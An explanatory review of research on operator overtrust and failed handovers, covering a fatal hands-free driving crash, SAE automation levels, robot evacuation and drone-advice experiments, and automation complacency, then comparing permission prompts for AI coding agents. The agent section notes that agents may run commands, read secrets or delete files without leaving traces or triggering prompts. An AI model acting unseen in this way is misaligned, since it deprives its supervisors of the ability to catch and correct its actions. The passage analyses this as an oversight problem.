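# Operator overtrust and failed handovers: what research on people working with robots found, and how far it applies to AI agents

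## Robots, their operators and the two kinds of handover

Many robots and automated vehicles do most of a job and leave a person responsible for the rest. This person, the operator, watches the machine and steps in when something goes wrong. Researchers study this arrangement largely because of two problems. Operators sometimes rely on the machine when they should not, often because of overtrust, which means trusting it more than its reliability in that situation warrants. They also sometimes take over too late or badly.

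A crash in San Antonio, Texas, is an example of both. On the evening of 24 February 2024, a man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E, following navigation directions to a charging station. He had switched on BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, which steers within the lane and controls speed on certain mapped highways while a camera on the steering column checks where the driver is looking. A Honda was stopped in the centre lane. A car ahead of the Ford changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda, but the Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) records that neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact.

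In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver was glancing back and forth between the road and the central screen, according to data from the driver-facing camera. Each look at the screen lasted between 1 and 1.6 seconds, while his three looks at the road added up to 0.4 seconds at most. Two weeks later, he told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, out of concern that the sensors would mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars. The owner's manual did not specifically mention that limit. Automatic emergency braking was on but detected no hazard. The NTSB named the driver's distraction, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation, as the probable cause. It listed the system's failure to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane as contributing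 factors.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call this division of labour supervisory control. The robot senses, decides and moves many times a second, while the operator sets the goal, watches, and intervenes when needed. In direct remote control, by contrast, every movement of the robot follows a movement of the operator's hand.

The idea took shape in the 1960s, in work on remote manipulators for space. Signals take time to reach a distant arm and the picture takes time to come back, so an operator who steers continuously is always correcting a position the arm has already left. Letting the arm do short stretches of work by itself avoids the problem. It also helps when there is no delay, because a robot can react to a slipping object faster than a distant person can. *Telerobotics* (2016), a handbook chapter, divides such a system into an operator's site, with its joysticks and monitors,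 and a remote site, with the robot and the objects it handles. In a car the two sites coincide, so the operator is exposed to the same dangers as the machine. In San Antonio that evidently wasn't enough to keep the operator attentive.

Most of the evidence on overtrust and failed handovers comes from four settings, which differ a good deal in what the person can do about an error.

A guide robot leads people somewhere, such as towards an exit during a fire alarm. The people following it usually can't control it, so if it takes a wrong turn, they can only stop following and find another way. To do that, they need some idea of their own about where the exit is.

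The driver of an automated car has a wheel and pedals and can normally overrule the system at any moment, but may not have enough time to do so.

Under shared control, also called shared autonomy, a person's commands and a robot arm's own plan steer the arm at the same time. Suppose a user pushes a joystick towards a table with two cups on it, and the software bends the arm's path towards the cup it predicts the user wants. If the prediction is wrong, the user can push against the help or, if the design allows, switch it off. Control does not transfer at a single moment, and the user has to infer from the arm's motion that it is heading for the wrong cup.

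Collaborative robots, or cobots, are built to work near people without a full safety fence. For example, a robot arm might hold a panel in place while a worker fastens it. The worker can step back, decline to take a part, or easily stop the robot by pressing a button, but their hands may already be in its way.

### Who watches the road

Driving needs more precise terms, because two cars that feel much the same to drive can give the driver different duties. SAE International's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). SAE International's flow chart for designers separates levels 2, 3 and 4, the ones that matter here, by whether the driver has to supervise the feature while it works normally and whether the feature relies on the driver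 to take over when it does not.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, partial automation | The driver, at all times | The driver, with or without a warning | Ford's BlueCruise |
| 3, conditional automation | The car, while the feature is on | The driver, when the car issues a request | BMW's Personal Pilot L3 |
| 4, high automation | The car, within a limited area or set of conditions | The car | Driverless taxis |

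Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, explained the boundaries between levels in an interview, SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). She said General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise is Level 2 because it does not guarantee a warning whenever something goes wrong, so its driver has to be ready for a car cutting in or a load falling off a truck. At Level 3 the driver may do other things but remains what the standard calls a fallback-ready user. Wendling added that a Level 3 car cannot sensibly give control back in the middle of an emergency. It has to deal with anything time-critical itself before passing the driving to the person. It may also be able to pull over unaided, but only a Level 4 car has to guarantee that in every case (a Level 3 car might fail on a bridge with no hard shoulder). By this standard, avoiding the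 stopped Honda in San Antonio was the driver's job because the car was operating at Level 2, but it would have been the car's job at Level 3.

A level of driving automation describes the role each party is designed to have, regardless of what they actually do. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting that role.

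Drivers do not reliably know which role they have. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, when no Level 3 car had yet reached the European market. They also suggest that hands-free Level 2 systems may be even harder to tell from Level 3. Marketing adds to the confusion. Wendling insisted there is no such thing as "Level 2-Plus", but Mercedes-Benz now sells a system described as Level 2++.

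That Mercedes system replaced a Level 3 one. In February, electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that Mercedes had paused its Level 3 programme and that BMW planned to drop its own with the April update of the 7 Series. BMW's Level 3 feature cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways at up to 60 km/h, but the driver could read emails. The hands-off Level 2 replacement runs at up to 130 km/h for an expected €1,450, but the driver has to watch the road again. Other makers are still working towards Level 3 or something like it. Volkswagen has started tests in Hefei, China, and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans an eyes-off system, first on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028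 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (Walford, 2026) reported that by December 2026 Level 4 driverless taxis had begun service on the Las Vegas Strip and fleets were growing on three continents, but the passengers in those taxis are not operators. People who own and drive an automated car usually have Level 2, which requires more of their attention than Level 3 or 4.

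### Handing over control, handing over objects

"Handover" has two meanings in this literature. A control handover transfers a task from machine to person or back. In driving research, the transfer to the person is called a takeover, and the signal that prompts it is a takeover request. An object handover is the physical passing of an item, such as a robot arm giving a worker a screwdriver. Papers on factory and household robots often use "handover" alone for objects, and papers on cars use it for control, so a reader of both can easily mistake findings about one for findings about the other. In both kinds of handover, the two parties face the difficulty of agreeing on the moment of transfer. The screwdriver falls if robot and worker both let go, and a car goes unsteered if it and the driver each leave the steering to the other.

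A control handover has six stages. For example, a driver may be reading emails in a Level 3 car as it approaches roadworks. The car sounds a chime and shows an icon (signal). The driver hears the chime and looks up (perception), sees that the lane closes ahead and that a van is alongside (understanding), and decides to brake instead of changing lanes (decision). The driver takes hold of the wheel and presses the brake (action), then takes some time to bring speed and lane position fully under control (stabilisation).

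*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 129 studies, describes much the same stages between signal and action, and counts the return of hands and feet to the controls as a separate stage. Takeover time, its measure, runs from the request, or from the first critical event on the road, to the driver's first intervention. It leaves out stabilisation, so a driver can have a short takeover time and still swerve into the next lane. The time budget runs from the request, or the first sign of danger, to the moment when it is too late to act.

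A handover can fail because the signal to take over comes too late. In a 2015 review summarised by Zhang and colleagues, Radlmayr and Bengler judged that less than seven seconds is too little time for a fully distracted driver. At the speed of the Ford in San Antonio, a car travels about 230 metres in seven seconds, so it would have to recognise an obstacle from at least that far away to give such a driver enough time.

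In a silent failure, the operator gets no signal and has to notice the problem unaided. This happened to the San Antonio driver, who received no alert from the monitoring system in the last five seconds and recalled no warning of any kind from the car. The driver's only signal was the sight of the Honda.

A system can also be wrong about its operator's attention, as it was in San Antonio. It alerted the driver to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again at 8 seconds. But its timer allowed five seconds of continuous looking away, and any forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer. During the final five seconds, the software classified the driver as attentive with medium to high confidence, though he looked at the road for less than a tenth of that time.

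The person may also not take over at all, whether because they are asleep, ill or unwilling. According to the NTSB, if a driver using BlueCruise keeps looking away after the first alert, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration or similar touch signal. If that fails too, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop where it cannot detect the lane lines. Slowing down in a live traffic lane is dangerous, as the stationary Honda showed, but a machine with no other fallback can do little else.

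### AI agents and their supervisors

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. Most current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A programmer might ask one to fix a bug, and it will read the code, edit several files, install a missing component and run the tests, choosing each step as it goes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person who sets the task normally also oversees it, because developers design agents to ask their users for approval as they work. That makes the programmer an operator in the same sense as the driver of a Level 2 car.

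An agent requests approval through a permission prompt. It pauses, shows the action it proposes and waits for a yes or no. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) examines prompts for changing files, running commands, and reading or sharing data. Phone apps use similar prompts to request access to a protected resource. A coding agent may instead request approval for a command it has just selected, so the person has to judge a particular action in the middle of a task.

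Supervision can also start earlier, with a plan. *Waypoint* (2026) presents a tool that lays out a coding agent's assumptions, its decisions and the criteria for accepting the result, so that a developer can revise them before authorising any work. Developers can also review the finished product, typically by reading the changed code. This cannot replace approving actions because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes, an agent may run commands or read secrets such as passwords without leaving any trace in the code it delivers. Some developers also watch the agent live, and many give part of the checking to other agents. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found that review was the part they delegated most.

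A permission prompt is an announced handover with hardly any time pressure compared with the driving sequence, because an agent can stay stopped for hours while the operator thinks, and a car at 75 mph can't. The difficulty is instead in understanding the situation and deciding what to do. Mitchell and colleagues argue that to judge a single request properly, the approver has to keep track of the agent's goal, plan, current state and past actions, from a record that grows faster than anyone can meaningfully review it. If the agent goes wrong in a step that triggers no prompt, the failure is silent, and the operator may not discover it until the final review, after the agent has already deleted the file or sent the data.

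## Overtrust: its definition and the experiments with faulty robots

The NTSB attributed the San Antonio driver's distraction to overreliance on the car. Reliance is behaviour, and the camera on the steering column recorded him looking at the screen while BlueCruise controlled the car. The footage could not show what he expected the system to do. He may have believed that the car would brake for a stopped vehicle, or he may equally have known that it might not and looked away out of habit. Only the mistaken belief would be overtrust, and the habit would need a different remedy.

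### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See whose terms researchers still use, treats trust as an attitude. People who trust a machine expect it to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Trust in this sense applies only when something they want depends on the machine.

Alan Wagner, one of the roboticists behind the evacuation experiments, gives risk a larger role in his definition of trust. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) uses his definition, in which trust is the belief that another party will act to reduce a risk one has taken. Experimenters who accept this definition have to make participants feel at risk without harming them, and the participants have to value what they could lose. Ten dollars, for example, matters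 much more to a penniless student than to a rich one.

Overtrust is trust that exceeds a machine's real capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Calibration is how closely trust and capabilities match. Wagner and colleagues later described overtrust in terms of risk too, saying that a person overtrusts a robot by underestimating the chance that it will make a mistake, the loss if it does, or both. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, quotes this description and distinguishes overtrust from complacency, which is a lack of vigilance and needs no active belief that the machine is better than it is.

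Parasuraman and Riley defined the standard terms for bad reliance on automation in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation for a task it can't do well, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse. But an operator can misuse a machine without overtrusting it, for instance by leaving it running while too busy to take over.

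Trust can also be about right on average and still be a poor guide. Lee and See call trust poorly resolved when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. They call it unspecific when people trust a machine as a whole instead of judging its functions separately. A driver with unspecific trust could easily have misjudged the Ford in San Antonio, whose cruise control, at high speed, did not slow for stationary vehicles. Watching the car keep its distance from moving traffic for months would have given the driver no grounds to trust it to slow for a stopped car.

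Researchers use "trust" and related terms differently. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) found no single definition of appropriate trust. It traces the term "trust calibration" to a 1994 paper that defined it by users' reliance, which is behaviour. *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) starts from trust as a willingness to rely on another party, which is closer to an intention. A report that "trust fell" can therefore refer to questionnaire answers, stated intentions or behaviour.

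### Why trust ratings and behaviour can disagree

Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so other factors can prevent trust from leading to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic system and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. An operator who trusts a machine fairly well may still do the job by hand because they have more confidence in their own skill.

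In an early study from 1994, Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. According to Mehrotra and colleagues' summary, the information helped people match their confidence to the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Some robot experiments measure both whether participants follow the robot and whether they report trusting it. Robinette and colleagues reasoned that participants who follow without reporting trust may have another motive, such as the novelty of following a robot, and that those who report trust but do not follow may be giving the answer they think sounds best.

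### When checking pays

Behaviour alone does not reveal overtrust for another reason: sometimes it is sensible not to check a machine. Let p be the probability that an action fails and L the loss if nobody catches the failure. Let d be the detection probability, meaning the chance that an operator who checks a failed action recognises the failure. A check costs c, in the same units as L. It prevents the loss only if the action has failed and the operator notices, so on average it saves d × p × L. Checking pays when

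d × p × L > c

Suppose a machine fails once in a thousand actions (p = 0.001), an uncaught failure costs $10,000 and a check takes $5 worth of the operator's time. Without checks, failures cost $10 per action on average. Each $5 check saves an average of $9 if the operator recognises nine failures in ten (d = 0.9), but only $3 if the operator recognises three in ten (d = 0.3), which is less than the check costs. The break-even point is d = 0.5.

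Suppose the sharp-eyed operator believes the machine fails only once in ten thousand actions. By that estimate a check saves only 90 cents, so the operator stops checking and is $4 worse off per action. This is overtrust, because the operator has underestimated p. The operator with d = 0.3 may know the exact failure rate and still reasonably decide not to check. An observer who saw that neither operator checks could not tell which one was overtrusting.

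Overtrust doesn't always change what people do. If the sharp-eyed operator estimated the failure rate at 0.0007, which is too low, the operator would still expect checking to save $6.30 and would carry on checking.

The test assumes that an operator who spots a failure can undo it at no further cost, and that checks never raise false alarms. It covers only whether to check, not whether to use the machine. Where d is low, the operator may be right to skip the check but wrong to use the machine, since they still lose $10 per action. It may be better to make failures easier to recognise, or to give the job to somebody who can recognise them.

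In the main experiments on overtrust in robots, researchers gave participants a reason to raise their estimate of p, usually by letting them watch the robot fail, and then checked whether they still relied on it.

### A fire alarm at Georgia Tech

Paul Robinette ran the evacuation experiment as part of his doctoral work. The team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them the study's real purpose. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher steered the robot. For some volunteers, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the conference room.

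While the volunteers sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red lights and pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had come in through, which was marked with exit signs, was in another direction.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) reported that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half it had guided badly a few minutes before. The researchers had expected that half to ignore it.

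The remaining volunteers took part in exploratory conditions with more blatant failures. For several of them, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. They too followed it when the alarm went off. In another condition, the robot made its mistake during the emergency itself, pointing to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Participants questioned that instruction, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, but some obeyed it. Most did not take the safe option of leaving the way they had come in. They did not necessarily enter the dark room, however, since this majority would also include anyone who stood next to the robot waiting for better directions.

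Thirteen people is a small sample for a claim about human nature. If one person in five would normally refuse to follow a robot that had just got lost, all thirteen volunteers would still follow it in about one experiment in 18. The volunteers' choice can also be defended. The hallway they knew was full of smoke, which was a good reason to consider another exit, and a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting might still have the correct fire exits stored. In Lee and See's terms, the volunteers had evidence about one function of the robot and had to guess about another. The dark room is better evidence of overtrust because the instruction looked wrong in itself.

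Habit probably doesn't explain why people followed the robot. The Georgia Tech Research Institute mentions earlier research in which people evacuating a building sometimes ignored a nearby emergency exit and left through the entrance they knew, whereas participants in this experiment followed the robot away from the familiar entrance.

### The same question in a virtual maze

Robinette, Howard and Wagner also put people recruited online in a computer maze built to resemble an office, and this time most participants lost their trust in a robot that failed. They played two rounds, and before each one they chose whether to have a robot guide them to the exit. An efficient robot reached the exit in about 30 seconds, a circuitous one took about 90 seconds, and an incorrect one went straight to the wrong corner and stopped. The robot behaved the same way in both rounds, but the participants did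 not know this.

In the first experiment, 106 people could each earn a one-dollar bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and reached zero after 90. Self-reported trust fell 53% after bad guidance, compared with 4% after good guidance. Of the 60 people whom the robot had guided badly, 42 chose it again, and 20 of those 42 did not say that they trusted it. The reason they gave most often was curiosity. The experimenters had told everyone that people typically earned about 50 cents without a robot and nothing with a bad one, so participants had reason to expect that choosing the robot out of curiosity would cost them about 50 cents. The researchers paid everyone the full bonus afterwards, but no participant knew that when choosing.

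In the second experiment, 129 people had to escape a simulated emergency instead of earning a bonus. The screen showed a countdown under the word "EMERGENCY!", and anyone still inside after 60 seconds did not survive the simulation. Trust again fell 53% after bad guidance, but this time use of the robot also fell. Only about half of the badly guided participants chose the robot again, while almost everyone with an efficient robot did. The correlation between using the robot in the second round and reporting trust in it (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.42 in the bonus experiment and 0.75 in the simulated emergency. Robinette and colleagues concluded that small payments may be a flawed way to study trust in dangerous situations, because people have other reasons to follow a robot when little is at stake.

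The emergency result fits earlier work on people who operate robots. Robinette and colleagues cite experiments by Desai and colleagues in which operators typically switched off a robot's autonomous mode after it performed poorly. They add that an evacuee, unlike an operator, cannot control the robot and can only choose between following its directions and following their own intuition.

The maze results seem to contradict those of the fire alarm experiment, where the robot's earlier bad guidance stopped nobody from following it, but the experiments differed in several ways. The maze robot had failed at finding an exit, the same task for which it was offered again, while the physical robot had failed at finding a conference room. Maze participants chose calmly from a menu before the clock started, whereas the volunteers at Georgia Tech opened a door onto smoke and found a robot already pointing.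 No experiment has varied these factors one at a time in the same building, so it is hard to know which mattered most.

In pilot studies for the maze, Robinette and colleagues tried four other kinds of faulty robot and dropped all of them. Participants were slow to recognise these failures or did not recognise them. One robot circled an obstacle, and participants needed several laps to realise that anything was wrong. Another went round a large part of the building, so nobody could tell it had failed until it had completed at least one loop, which could take several minutes. A third got close to the exit and then kept running into a wall, and participants did not understand that it was stuck. The fourth searched everywhere except where the exit was, then started again, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes.

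The researchers removed these robots because the sessions took too long, but the removal affects what the main results mean. The 53% fall in trust is the response to failures selected because people could recognise them. Even then, a few participants wrote that they had not realised the robot had done badly. When a failure looks like a thorough search, a follower may have almost no chance of detecting it for many minutes, and so no reason to revise their trust. The people who walked behind the searching robot for a quarter of an hour may not have been overtrusting it, since they had never seen the building and had nothing to compare the robot's route with.

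### Odd requests and a locked door

In the evacuation experiments the robot was offering help. Other researchers had robots ask for things.

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues had participants meet a home companion robot that either worked correctly or behaved erratically. The robot then made unusual requests, such as asking them to pour orange juice into a flower pot or throw away somebody's private letters. Participants who met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked as those who met the working one. The kind of request had more effect, with participants less willing to do things they could not undo.

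This is the clearest case of behaviour not matching trust ratings, but it is weak evidence that people overtrusted the robot. Someone can agree to water a plant with juice without believing that the robot is competent. A participant who thinks the robot is broken might still pour the juice because the plant belongs to the laboratory. Participants were more careful when the damage was permanent, which suggests that they were weighing L, the possible loss, even though the robot's record made little difference to them.

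In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) tested overtrust outside the laboratory. They placed a small wheeled robot with a camera at two Harvard student residences that required a swipe card to enter. When someone approached, a hidden operator had the robot say, "Hello! Would you let me in?" Signs at every entrance told residents not to let strangers follow them in, and less than a week earlier the students had received an email warning about thieves who did so.

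| Situation | People on their own who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asking to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Plain robot asking to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Robot with a box of cookies, asking to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

People on their own responded differently when the robot carried cookies. In that condition, it wore the branding of an invented company, Robot Grub, and announced that it was making a delivery. Nearly everyone interviewed afterwards said they had thought it was delivering cookies. Those who met the plain robot often said they couldn't work out what it was for.

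In 15 of the 72 trials somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those 15 the robot got help. The researchers write that the participants did not appear to be joking. But they counted remarks made in interviews after the encounter, when they asked everyone about concerns or hesitations, as well as remarks made at the door. Some participants may therefore have thought of a bomb only when a researcher asked, rather than when they decided whether to help. The apparent link between mentioning a bomb and helping was not statistically significant.

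Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust, which they define as an unfounded belief that the robot will neither deceive nor endanger anyone. They acknowledge that Lee and See's definition fits the case poorly, because the robot was not helping the students with any goal of their own. Students may also have let the robot in out of politeness. People hold doors for other people too, so letting a robot in isn't evidence of special trust in robots. In a US government test that Booth and colleagues cite, undercover agents tried to follow airport employees into restricted areas and succeeded in 71 of 75 attempts. One student admitted that she had let the robot in only to share the video.

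### Random advice about drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants never saw the robot fail, although its advice was worthless. They played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

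The robot turned towards the photographs as if studying them, but it did not process them. It disagreed in half the trials, regardless of who was right. In the first experiment, 135 students changed their answer in 58.3% of the trials where the robot disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Their initial answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% after a disagreement. A second experiment repeated the task online with 423 people, who were older on average and more varied than the students. They changed their answer in 67.3% of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.

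The robot's physical presence and human likeness had little effect on whether people changed their answers. Students reversed their answers just as readily for a life-sized robot in the room as for a projection of it on a screen. Online, people changed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that answered in a text box, and in 67.9% with a talking humanoid. If this holds for evacuations, physical presence may not explain why the people who followed the Georgia Tech robot behaved differently from the people in the maze, though judging photographs is very different from escaping a fire.

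When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, it makes sense to side with the one who is right more often. The online participants believed the robot was the better judge, rating its ability at the task 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own 2.85. Their mistake was to overestimate the robot, which fits the definition of overtrust well.

It is less clear whether the participants should have known better. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they could have inferred that something was wrong, because the robot disagreed with them half the time and had said that it was fallible. But nobody told the participants which answers were correct. Even a flawless robot would disagree with someone who is right 72% of the time in three or four trials out of 12 on average, and in six or more about one time in eleven. Six disagreements are therefore only slight evidence that the robot is useless. The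 experiment shows how far people will trust a machine when they are unsure of themselves and can't check it. It doesn't show them ignoring evidence of failure, whereas the fire alarm experiment appeared to.

### Other explanations

People may have followed these robots for reasons that have little to do with what they thought of the robots' abilities.

Participants may have followed the robots out of obedience to the experimenter. The Georgia Tech researchers had asked their volunteers to follow the robot to the conference room, and a volunteer could easily have thought the instruction still applied when the alarm sounded. The experiment can't separate trust in the robot from trust in the university that had supplied it. The home companion experiment can't either, because an odd request from a robot looks like part of the study. In the maze, people could decline the robot with a click, and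 in the emergency version about half did so after bad guidance, so obedience cannot have been very strong there. The locked-door experiment rules out obedience almost completely, because participants had no contact with the researchers until it was over and most did not know they were in an experiment.

The Georgia Tech team proposed that the robot itself might also have acted as an authority in the evacuation. According to Booth and colleagues, several participants said that the illuminated sign had made the robot seem more legitimate. The idea has some independent support from an experiment, described by Aroyo and colleagues, in which a very human-like robot got people to obey morally controversial requests that broke rules set beforehand. The plain robot at Harvard had no authority, and most people who were alone refused to let it in. Carrying a box of cookies gave it an apparent purpose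 but still no authority, and that was enough to get it in.

Holbrook and colleagues argue that their participants were not merely deferring, because those who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often, as one would expect if they were responding to its supposed competence. However, participants rated the robot after the trials. Someone who had just reversed several decisions on its advice had a motive to call it intelligent, so the reversals may partly explain the ratings.

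Time pressure cannot be the whole explanation. It may have contributed in the evacuation, but people in the maze also faced a countdown and still abandoned a robot that had failed. At the student residences, nobody was in a hurry. In the drone task, the photographs went by quickly, but participants had unlimited time to decide. Uncertainty seems to have mattered more. In the student experiment, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed their answer.

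The hardest possibility to exclude is that participants did not believe in the danger. Everyone in the maze and drone experiments knew that it was a simulation. Some still took it seriously. Drone operators were more reluctant to change a verdict of "civilian" than a verdict of "enemy", as people would be if the thought of killing bothered them. Real smoke and a real alarm are more convincing than a screen, but a volunteer at Georgia Tech who guessed that the fire was staged had nothing to lose by following the robot. In the checking test, L is about zero for such a person, so no check is worth making however unreliable the robot is, and the person follows it out of curiosity or politeness. The locked-door experiment is again the strongest on this point, because the building, its residents and the recent thefts were all real. There, 13 of the 16 people who were alone when they met the plain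 robot did not let it in.

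## Why reliable automation lowers attention

In most of the experiments with faulty robots, participants had recently watched the robot fail. At work, operators more often supervise a machine that has run properly for weeks, so they have little reason to check it and little else to do. Psychologists were studying this problem in pilots and plant operators long before anyone built emergency evacuation robots.

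### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can add to the human operator's difficulties instead of removing them. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

She argues that designers who think of people as unreliable automate everything they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, whether or not people are good at them.

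Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced plant operators brought a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while beginners made it swing above and below the target. An expert who has only watched the process for years may control it like a beginner. If the process starts to swing, they can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy corrections. Operators also usually have to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which demands more skill than normal operation.

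Operators also need knowledge to take over. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they take over. In manual plants, they would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in within seconds can't do this and acts on very little information.

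Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe, 2025) argues that neither expertise nor motivation prevents this decline, and that even experienced meditators have lapses. Plants therefore use alarms to monitor the readings, but someone still has to notice when an alarm is broken. Requiring operators to log the readings doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

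Companies often install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then ask the operator to check them. Because the computer weighs too many factors too quickly for a person to follow, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Her argument applies most strongly where the operator has to act quickly and the process can't simply stop. If shutting down is easy and cheap, she wrote, the system should do it automatically, but an aircraft in flight doesn't have that option. The argument doesn't apply to a plant with frequent alarms, because dealing with them gives the operator plenty of practice.

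### Complacency, lost awareness and lost skill

Bainbridge's argument contains three separate problems that an operator can have: complacency (checking too rarely), loss of situation awareness and loss of manual skill. Situation awareness means knowing what state a system is in, understanding what that implies and anticipating what will happen next. Later writers often combine these problems. For example, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity" as a loss of both situation awareness and manual skill. Complacency often leads to a loss of situation awareness, but each of the three problems can occur alone.

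An operator can be complacent without losing awareness or skill. Suppose a pharmacist stops checking the pill counts of a dispensing machine that makes a dangerous mistake about once a month. If the machine happens to make no mistakes for the next few weeks, the pharmacist will be right about what is in every bottle and can still count pills well.

An operator who has just walked into Bainbridge's control room lacks only awareness of the plant's current state. The operator ran the same plant by hand yesterday, so their skills are fresh, and they have not neglected any checks because the shift has not begun. But if a pipe bursts at that moment, they will not know which valves are open.

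A conscientious operator of an automated plant may stay attentive but lose the skill to control it by hand. The operator follows the temperature and pressure on the displays and sees immediately that the controller has failed. But after ten years of not touching the controls, the operator turns the heat down too far, then up too far, and makes the process oscillate.

The remedies differ too. The pharmacist needs a reason to check more often, the arriving operator needs time or a good briefing, and the conscientious operator needs practice. More driving practice would not have helped in the San Antonio crash, because the driver did not react at all.

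### Constant reliability in a flight simulator

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Across two experiments, 40 people used a PC-based flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed, and it did miss some.

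For some participants, the automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions the routine missed.

The constant condition included automation that was consistently poor, so high reliability cannot be the whole explanation. Participants may have settled into a routine when the automation behaved predictably, and kept checking it when its performance varied. The half-hour limit on vigilance does not explain the result either, because participants caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Their monitoring suffered when they also had to steer and manage fuel.

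Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the conclusion that such operators are complacent. Someone with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. A low detection rate therefore isn't enough to show complacency. The rule for when checking is worthwhile applies to each look, so to show it, researchers have to calculate how often an operator should look and then find that the operator looks less often than that.

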